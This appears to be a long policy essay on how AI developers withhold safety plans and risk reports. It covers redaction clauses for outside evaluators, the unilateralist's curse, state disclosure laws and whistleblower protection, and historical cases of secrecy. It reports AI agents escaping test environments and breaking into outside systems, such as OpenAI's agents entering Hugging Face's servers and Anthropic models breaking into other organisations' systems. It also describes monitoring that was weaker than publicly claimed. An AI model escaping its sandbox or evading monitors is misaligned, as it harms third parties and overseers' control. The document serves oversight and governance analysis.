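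Having an employee watch the evaluators seems the worst of the ideas. Staff will say less in front of a colleague who reports to management, and the company will learn what the evaluators suspect before they finish investigating. If the evaluators use company laptops, the company can instead log the files they open and examine the log only if it has evidence of a leak.

### Keeping secrets without losing the power to warn

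Reuters quoted another person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies as saying that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. Anthropic's estimate of effective compute, which METR agreed should be withheld, was an example. No contract can remove that conflict, and companies would soon refuse access to a reviewer that published everything it thought relevant.

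A reviewer who needs permission to publish can't be relied on to warn anyone, because the developer is most likely to refuse when the findings are worst. Even a veto that the developer never uses can affect a report, since the reviewer knows about it while writing. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and readers know this only because METR was free to tell them.

The two concerns are easier to reconcile than the autumn's dispute suggests, because a warning usually needs much less detail than a proof. The public heard the main finding of METR's November assessment, for example, even though it could not check the best evidence. A contract can protect the conclusion absolutely and let the developer argue about the evidence:

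> The developer may require the removal of information in the categories listed in the annex. It must give a reason for each cut within 15 working days. It may not remove or reword the questions the reviewer asked, the answers, the reviewer's confidence in them, or the number of cuts. The reviewer may say how each cut affects the report and whether the reviewer objected to the cut. Either party may publish this contract.

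Under this clause, if the two sides disagree, the developer has the final say on publishing technical details, because publication cannot be undone, and the reviewer has the final say on its own conclusions. If a conclusion would itself help an attacker, the reviewer could publish a more general version at once ("one safeguard does not work as described") and the rest when the agreed delay ends. The same wording would work for an unreleased model, which the reviewer would not need to name.

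The developer could still punish a reviewer by ending the project or not offering another. The September letter asked for protection from retaliation, and a contract can provide some. If the developer ends a review early, the contract can require it to give its reasons in writing, pay any agreed fee in full, and let the reviewer publish the findings so far on the same terms. The contract can't force the developer to invite the reviewer back. Reviewers with several sources of income can bear that risk more easily than those with one large client.

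New evaluators don't need a separate approval clause. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Anthropic could send a new evaluator its corrections in writing, and the evaluator could append any it rejected to the report. Readers could then judge whether the evaluator had misunderstood the model or the company disliked the result.

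## Deciding who decides and who can overrule them

Under a contract like that, the developer makes the final decision on technical details. But some of its many employees must decide which passages to cut before any reviewer can object. The engineer who wrote the monitoring section understands it best, but also has the most to lose if readers learn that the monitor works badly. If any employee who favoured openness could publish the passage, the least cautious one would in effect decide for everybody.

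### How one person can defeat everyone else's judgement

Suppose five employees each have a copy of a passage that should stay private because it would help someone make a weapon. Each is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should see it. If any of them can release it alone, it stays private only when all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that the passage gets out. With ten employees, the chance of release rises to 65%.

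Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can arise even if nobody is reckless or selfish. Each person misjudges the value of publishing to some degree, and the person who publishes is usually the one who overestimates it most. The more people who can publish without the others' agreement, the more likely it is that one of them has overestimated the value by a large amount.

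Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If the passage ought to be public, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, there is a 41% chance that it stays hidden. Companies can end up with this arrangement without choosing it. A document may need approval from the legal, security, communications and product teams. Any of them can strike out a sentence, and people rarely get into trouble for doing so.

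If the five decide by majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least three make the same mistake. That would happen less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Colleagues who have read the same briefing and answer to the same manager will often make the same mistakes, so the true figure is higher, but a vote should still do much better than letting any one of them decide alone or giving each a veto.

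Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone who could act alone should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to. Suppose one of five people favours publication and the other four, who are equally good judges with the same information, oppose it. If both answers were equally likely at the start and each judgement is independent and 90% reliable, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. But if the four never really judged the matter, or kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, their silence is hardly evidence.

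*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, applies the unilateralist's curse to competing companies. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to scale up and release dangerous models. Publishing research indiscriminately therefore favours the least careful groups.

Developers can face the same problem with a safety plan when several of them share a weakness. If one trick gets past five companies' filters, the first company to describe it publicly exposes the other four. Chainguard took a similar risk on other people's behalf when it shipped the PHP fix before the embargo ended. A developer should consult the other affected companies before publishing details of a shared weakness, but give them a deadline so that the slowest can't hold up publication indefinitely.

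### Five possible deciders

| Decider | What they know | Likely bias | Suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's authors | More than anyone about each passage | Towards hiding their own mistakes | Proposing cuts and giving reasons |
| An internal review board | A good deal, and it can question the authors | Towards what senior managers want | Deciding routine cases |
| The company's directors | Little detail, but they can overrule managers | Towards protecting the company's value | Settling disputes |
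| An outside panel | Only what the company shows it | Depends on who picks and pays the members | Checking the cuts and objecting to bad ones |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Towards its own government's interests | Setting the rules and punishing abuse |

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, has worked on how AI researchers and laboratories should review papers before publication. It questions whether authors are the right people to assess the dangers of their own work, because they know the subject but rarely have training in risk assessment. Their incentives can also favor either publishing or withholding. A company can gain from being first to release something that others build on, but it may also be tempted to hold back harmless work out of caution. Partnership on AI also warns of what Crootof called the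 pretext problem, where a policy adopted in the name of responsibility really protects intellectual property.

Partnership on AI drafted questions for researchers to ask about their own work and listed ways to time its release. Researchers can wait until a defence is ready, publish in stages, announce a date in advance, or set a date to reconsider. They can also wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing. Waiting for an event would suit a passage that a developer withholds to avoid helping rivals, since the reason for withholding it disappears once a rival has published its own version.

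A laboratory's internal review can be anything from a checklist to an approval process with several stages. Partnership on AI cautions that researchers may avoid an overly cumbersome review, so it suggests a quick way to clear low-risk work. It also worries that smaller organisations would not have the resources for the elaborate reviews that large ones might make standard.

Wasil and colleagues offer a more detailed design. Each developer would set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. In their example, five volunteers from these teams first skim a paper to decide whether it needs review. If it does, they read it in full, consider the short-term and long-term consequences, and advise the company's leaders to publish all of it, part of it or none of it. A deadline of perhaps two weeks keeps them from delaying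 harmless work.

The workload looked manageable when Wasil and colleagues proposed a review board. They expected it to fully review only three to ten major decisions, and OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022. One long risk report could easily contain more than ten proposed cuts, so a board for safety plans would have to decide most of them by written rules.

Before the board meets, the researchers would fill in a questionnaire about possible misuse, effects on competition between developers, and alternatives to full disclosure. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence from surgery and aviation that simple checklists can reduce accidents. But they expect the questionnaire to do little if people treat it as a formality, and they warn that the researchers may use it to justify a decision they have already made.

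The main weakness of their proposal is that it lets each company choose whether the board's decisions are binding. A company can ignore a board that only advises, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members may fear retaliation if they recommend against publishing something they know their leaders want to publish. With a safety plan, the pressure will often be to withhold information instead, since managers may prefer to keep a bad test result quiet.

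The membership also needs to change. Wasil and colleagues had papers and models in mind, where the greater danger is usually that a company releases too much, and people from safety and security teams are well placed to notice that. With a safety plan, the same people may have built the monitor whose failures the plan describes. Members should not vote on passages about their own work, and at least one member should represent outside readers by asking what they could no longer check after each cut.

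An outside panel is less exposed to such pressure. Partnership on AI suggests a pool of experts who would advise on difficult publication decisions under strict nondisclosure agreements. A coordinator would invite a few suitable members for each case, so the developer couldn't pick sympathetic ones. The pool could include security specialists, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers, who are used to imagining how technology could go wrong. Companies that followed the advice might earn a certificate. But the panel, like the US biosecurity board, could only advise.

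Directors and regulators have the power that a panel lacks, but it would be impractical for either to read every paragraph. Directors can instead hear appeals. A regulator can say which reasons for secrecy are acceptable and inspect a sample of the redactions, which needs far fewer staff than approving each one in advance.

It also helps to decide separately whether to publish a passage and whether to show it to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, because publishing is much riskier. No individual should be able to order publication, and the board should publish a disputed passage only if a majority agrees. The confidential reviewer should get the passage unless a majority of the board objects, and should be able to appeal an objection to the directors. These rules prevent any one person from exposing a secret or hiding a flaw from everyone outside the company. If the board misses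 its deadline, the passage should go to the reviewer, so that the board can't block review by delaying.

### What the law lets a developer cut

Lawmakers have mostly let the developer make the first decision about what to withhold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, allows a developer to redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, and keep the removed text for five years.

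New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rule. The law firm Davis Polk notes that cuts must be "necessary" for one of the permitted purposes, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

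These laws don't permit a developer to cut a passage just because it is embarrassing or could speed up rivals. Anthropic gave the risk of speeding up rivals as its reason for the cuts to METR's November assessment, but that was METR's own document, not a framework that one of these laws requires. To make a similar cut in such a framework, a developer would have to show that the passage was a trade secret or argue that faster rivals would endanger the public. The public-danger argument might be sincere, but it would be new, and a court or regulator could ask for evidence.

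Neither redaction rule requires companies to send the full text to an official. California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and New York's Department of Financial Services will normally get similar summaries every three months. The full text stays with the company, so the duty to keep it for five years will matter mostly after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to compare what the company knew with what it published.

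Investigators would also need to know that nobody had rewritten the stored text. Wasil and colleagues propose a technique that would help, though they intended it to let scientists claim credit for unpublished findings. Robert Hooke did this in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram, which proved he had found it first without revealing it. The modern equivalent is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Changing even a comma in the document changes the fingerprint. A developer could print the full plan's fingerprint in the public version. It would reveal nothing about the plan, and anyone who later obtained the full text could use it to confirm that the text was the original.

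Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could hardly check whether a company follows its plan by reading only the public version, so at least one outsider per company will probably see much of what the public can't. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version has neither.

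The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials the most access. Companies that sign it agree to let the European Commission's AI Office read their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national-security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials in Brussels may therefore read passages of an American company's plan that officials in its home state have never seen. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

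A developer that has to prepare an unredacted version for EU regulators can't easily argue that it is too dangerous for any outsider to read. A reviewer who hears that argument should ask which regulators already have the unredacted version.

### When an employee thinks the decision is wrong

The company's own staff are more likely than any of these officials to notice that a cut hides something important. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives,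 who cited The New York Times. The members added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

An employee who loses such an argument could publish the evidence, but the unilateralist's curse applies to leaks too. If 1,000 employees can read a dangerous passage, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding to post it online, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. Telling a director, a regulator or a reviewer bound by confidentiality is much safer, because that person can check the employee's judgement before an attacker learns anything. So a company that wants to prevent leaks has good reason to make these routes easy and safe to use.

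SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators, researchers at nonprofits or journalists. An employee who takes a concern to METR, which may understand it better than a state official would, can't rely on this part of the law.

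The gap became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

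OpenAI said that the three dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information by going outside company procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement, OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

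The researchers disagree with OpenAI. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied being the source of a press report about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

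Reports emerged later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Disappearing messages are a common precaution against thieves, but they leave both sides without a record of what anyone shared.

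Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and each could be partly true. An employee with a justified concern can still break a reasonable rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against employees who raise unwelcome concerns. The effect on colleagues is much the same either way. If they believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and the evaluator may mistake their silence for agreement.

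The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. But that month it also limited which employees Apollo may talk to freely, which is close to the restrictions the researchers feared.

Clearer rules would have helped whichever side is right. A developer should give each employee who deals with an evaluator a written list of what they may share, and name someone who will answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. The company can then show which rule an employee broke by sharing something that is not on the list, and it can't later call a conversation misconduct if the employee kept to the list.

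A company should also not be the only judge when it dismisses someone who has been working with an outside reviewer. A committee of directors, or an investigator the committee appoints, could read the evidence in private and publish a short finding on whether the stated reason was true and whether the company had treated similar breaches the same way, without having to reveal what the employee had shared.

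OpenAI has not published such a finding. The House members asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted a promise that the company would not fire people who shared safety information. That promise would be too broad if it covered a recipe for a weapon or the location of the decoy files. A better promise would protect any employee who takes a concern to a regulator, a director or an outside reviewer already allowed to see the material, even if the concern is mistaken.

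## Cases where withheld plans went unchecked

Protecting people who raise a concern does little good if nobody has to act on it. In 1983, engineers at a Soviet nuclear plant discovered that an emergency shutdown could briefly increase their reactor's power. The chief designer told the other plants with the same type of reactor and promised to correct the fault, but never did. Three years later, one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl.

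People often cite such disasters as proof that secrecy is dangerous. Whether each one shows this depends on its details, which differ a good deal.

| Case | What people withheld, and from whom | Stated reason | What was wrong | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The causes of an earlier accident, from the operators; the shutdown flaw, from foreign experts | None given | Emergency rods could raise the reactor's power | Independent reactor physicists |
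| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018 to 2020 | Research on making AI safe, from most people outside the institute | It might speed up dangerous AI | The research made too little progress | Other researchers, perhaps |
| US framework for reviewing AI models, 2026 | The rules of the review, from Congress and the public | National security, among others | Nobody outside can tell | Evaluators, allied governments, smaller developers |
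| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Examples of monitoring and details of research speed, from the public | Misuse and commercial sensitivity, in general terms | The public version was too reassuring | METR, once it had the private version |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 to 1945 | A calculation of whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air, from everyone outside the Manhattan Project | War | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Physicists inside the project |

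It is harder to say whether secrecy caused the harm in each case or only accompanied it.

### Chernobyl: a warning that changed nothing

Operators of an RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, slowed the chain reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, explains a flaw in the rods' design. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below them. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. In an emergency shutdown, the rod took 18 seconds to go in fully, and as it came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

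The effect was dangerous only in unusual conditions, which many people in the Soviet nuclear industry apparently thought would never occur. Almost all of those conditions were present on 26 April 1986. Operators running a test had withdrawn nearly all the rods, and the reactor was in a state where more steam increased its power, which made more steam. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge that destroyed the reactor, but the IAEA report concludes that the rods probably contributed decisively.

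The people who could have corrected the flaw in the RBMK reactor knew about it, so secrecy does not explain why it survived. After engineers found the flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, the chief design organisation told every plant with an RBMK that it would restrict the complete withdrawal of control rods. It never did, and the matter seems to have been forgotten.

But Chernobyl's operators lacked other information they needed. They didn't know the nature or causes of a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which had exposed weaknesses in the same design. After that accident, the authorities added a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly across the core. They did not know that breaking it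 also made the reactor much less stable. The computer that calculated the rod equivalent stood about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

The operators had a rule without the reason for it, like someone reading a safety plan after the developer has removed the evidence. When the test went badly that night, they could not tell how dangerous it would be to break the rule. A developer takes a similar risk when it keeps the reasons for its safety limits from most of its own staff.

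Secrecy had a clearer effect after the accident. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking rules, and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which reported on the meeting that year, found this explanation plausible and published a correction in 1992. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, but they did not.

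The Soviet experts had, however, given the meeting a good deal of data. When foreign analysts tried to reproduce the surge on computers, some found that the weaknesses described in Vienna were too small to match the published timing, and they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders had found the most important omission in an incomplete and partly false account within about a year, because its numbers did not fit together. They could have done little with a statement that only blamed the operators.

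Investigators inside the Soviet Union also struggled to get data. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's design bureau and its scientific supervisors had refused to hand over recordings from its control instruments. Those organisations had designed and approved the reactor, so they had a strong interest in who was blamed.

The advisory group believed that independent review before the accident would "surely" have exposed the design's faults. That is probably true, but engineers had already found the rod flaw, so a reviewer would also have needed the power to keep the reactors shut, or at least to restrict how operators used them, until someone fixed the rods. The Soviet regulator was not independent and could not resist the pressure to produce electricity.

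### Research that outsiders could not judge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, studies how to keep highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. In its *2018 Update* (November 2018), MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that new results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall.

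MIRI was pursuing what it called deconfusion, which meant finding ways to think clearly about questions that people can barely state without talking nonsense. Its director, Nate Soares, worried that a better understanding of how minds work would help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea should be made public. MIRI still published some of its work. The same month, its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) advertised new public posts on decision theory and a series called Embedded Agency.

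In late 2020 the institute announced that its undisclosed research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 the institute had turned to policy and public outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the change for its humility.

Nobody can say how much secrecy contributed to the failure, because no similar group worked openly on the same ideas. Someone outside might have recognised a dead end in 2018 and saved the institute two years, or made a half-finished idea work. But the problem was extremely hard, many open research programmes fail too, and the institute's earlier published work had not solved it either. Outsiders would also have needed months to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking before they could offer useful criticism.

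The case that secrecy did harm is stronger for the period after the work had failed. The institute published its conclusion with little technical detail, so other researchers could not learn which approaches it had tried or why they did not work. Someone may now be spending years on an idea that the institute abandoned in 2019. The original reason for secrecy had also weakened. It still had some force, because an idea that fails to make AI safe might still make it more capable. If the institute had set a date to reconsider each result, someone would have had to decide whether that result still needed to be secret.

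MIRI reported its own failure, which an organisation concerned mainly with its reputation would have been slow to do. But its donors and colleagues still had to take the verdict on trust, as they had the early optimism. A few outside researchers, bound to confidentiality but free to publish a one-paragraph opinion, could have given them an independent assessment at little risk.

### The US government's unpublished framework

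On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a review of the most capable AI models before release. The agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and "trusted partners" could also use a model early.

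The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August. Companies that weren't invited did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. British officials would have wanted to know this before their institute had to wait for access to new models that autumn.

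People on both the left and the right called for publication. In September more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the text. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) relayed reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. A large company that knows what reviewers will ask can prepare months ahead, which gives it an advantage over small companies that have to guess.

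Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme it has not seen, and that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government's review covers dangers they are studying. The complaint's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. If the framework doesn't test whether a model might escape as OpenAI's agents did, the evaluators who investigated the incident would be among the first to notice, but only if they could read the framework.

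The government has given varying reasons for withholding the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that early on it cited national security and said the document was still changing. In August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages in response to the lawsuit, but greyed out nearly all of them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

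The fullest explanation came on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

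- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A draft of an executive order, also seven pages long, discusses the legal authority for the programme. The government again cites the confidentiality of advice.
- The other 28 records are messages that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

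The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages, because a thief who wants an unreleased model would find it useful to know which firms already have it. Some of those firms may have poor security. The classified benchmark, which Protect Democracy did not request, also deserves protection, like any set of test questions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

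The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The letter of 30 October states that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The national-security exemption protects only properly classified information, so the August official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the text afterwards. The government also says it can't release any part separately. All seven pages are unlikely to be that sensitive, since the June order had already made public the 30 days of access, the trusted partners and the kinds of confidentiality rule the framework should contain. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

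It is also odd that the companies have read the rules and the independent experts have not, since an inspector normally hides the details of an inspection from the company being inspected. The secrecy may partly serve the companies. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's advice to developers, calls the order's confidentiality protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. That is a good reason to protect what companies submit, but it only weakly supports hiding the submission procedure.

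Unlike the rods at Chernobyl, the framework has no known fault, and nobody has shown that its secrecy has caused harm. But a fault could do serious harm, either by clearing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. In June, before the framework existed, a Commerce Department directive led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within ninety minutes, and the department lifted its controls 18 days later. Companies and their customers have a reasonable interest in knowing what would lead to another such order.

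### A risk report that outsiders checked late

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, 2026. It ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The public version was forthcoming. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, with a section on the monitoring's limitations.

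Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do great harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

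They had read the internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one, and those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The monitoring section shows why it is unsafe to assume, as readers often do, that a company's redacted safeguards are better than it can safely describe. Even honest cuts remove failures more often than successes, so the remaining text tends to make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

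METR calls the review relatively lightweight. Its staff worked only from the internal report, without the desks, interviews and internal tools that METR's embedded team has had since October. Someone with the full text and enough expertise could have reached the same view in August, before the public version came out, and asked Anthropic to add a sentence about how the monitoring had failed.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research. It found that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research. METR had already criticised the company on this subject in its May review of the February report. Anthropic had since changed its threshold for automated research, but the public wording was still more reassuring than the private text.

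In this case, withholding text directly caused the misleading impression, because the private version contained the doubts that public readers needed. The harm seems to have been small, since METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, the date the report assessed. But METR's correction, which concerned the speedup of Anthropic's research, came sixteen weeks after that date. If the company was working at about twice its earlier pace, it did as much in those weeks as it would once have done in more than seven months. A four-month check is therefore less useful when a developer's research is speeding up.

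Other mistakes in Anthropic's safety work had little to do with secrecy, because the company had not noticed them. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to ai.rud.is, and Anthropic had to revise a past rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. Publishing the earlier plan in full would not have revealed the gap.

Outside review can still help with such mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, with an AI agent doing much of the work. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which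 contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts before METR had read them, because simply having to prepare material for an outsider made staff look again. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, before either organization knew about the break-in, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. Both would certainly have wanted this evidence, though it does not prove their conclusion wrong.

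### A secret that people inside the wall checked

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world.

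Hans Bethe, another member of the group, checked the idea and soon concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. Very hot gas radiates energy quickly, and he found that the air would cool faster than fusion could heat it. Others on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build the bomb, studied the problem in more detail. The project tested its first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. In a secret 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that the energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

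The public knew nothing about this, yet the analysis got a serious check. Bethe was one of the best nuclear physicists in the world and was free to tell Teller that he was wrong. The question had a fairly precise answer, which a second person could calculate independently. Physicists who let a mistake through would have died along with everyone else, so they had little reason to go easy on a colleague.

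AI developers can copy some of this by giving a full plan to a skilled colleague who had no part in writing it and rewarding that person for finding mistakes. But AI evaluators still lack the settled methods that Cotra wants, so two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree. The temptation to be lenient is also greater, because a mistake in a risk report will probably not kill its author soon, while a delayed release could cost the company money at once.

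The physicists were also poorly placed to decide how much risk was acceptable. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance. Whoever was right, a few people working on a weapon judged the risk for more than two billion others. The war gave them excellent reasons not to ask the public, but a company that sells software would find it harder to justify doing the same.

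Internal checks can also fail. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. These scientists also had great expertise and a strong motive to calculate the yield correctly. A physicist outside the programme might have questioned the assumption, but few outsiders had studied that reaction, and sharing the details of the bomb would have been extremely dangerous.

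### Why the known cases mislead

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong or because someone later made the files public. Cases where secrecy worked are less likely to be documented. If an attacker gave up because a safety plan did not reveal a filter's weak point, neither the attacker nor the developer is likely to publish an account, and the developer may never know it happened.

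Suppose organisations withhold 200 safety analyses, of which 20 contain a serious mistake. Suppose also that half of the mistaken ones eventually become public through an accident, a lawsuit or a later review, while only one in fifty of the sound ones becomes public, through a historian's research. The public will then hear about ten mistaken analyses and about four sound ones. Someone who relied on the known cases would conclude that about 70% of withheld analyses are seriously wrong, when the true figure is 10%.

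The bias also runs the other way. Ten of the mistaken analyses in that example never come to light, and failures are hardest to discover where secrecy is most thorough. The flaw in the RBMK's control rods might be unknown today if the reactor had not exploded, or if the Soviet delegation had given fewer numbers at the Vienna meeting. The harm from publication is also hard to measure. Nobody can count the attacks that published details made easier, so the years without a known attack after the H5N1 papers are weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

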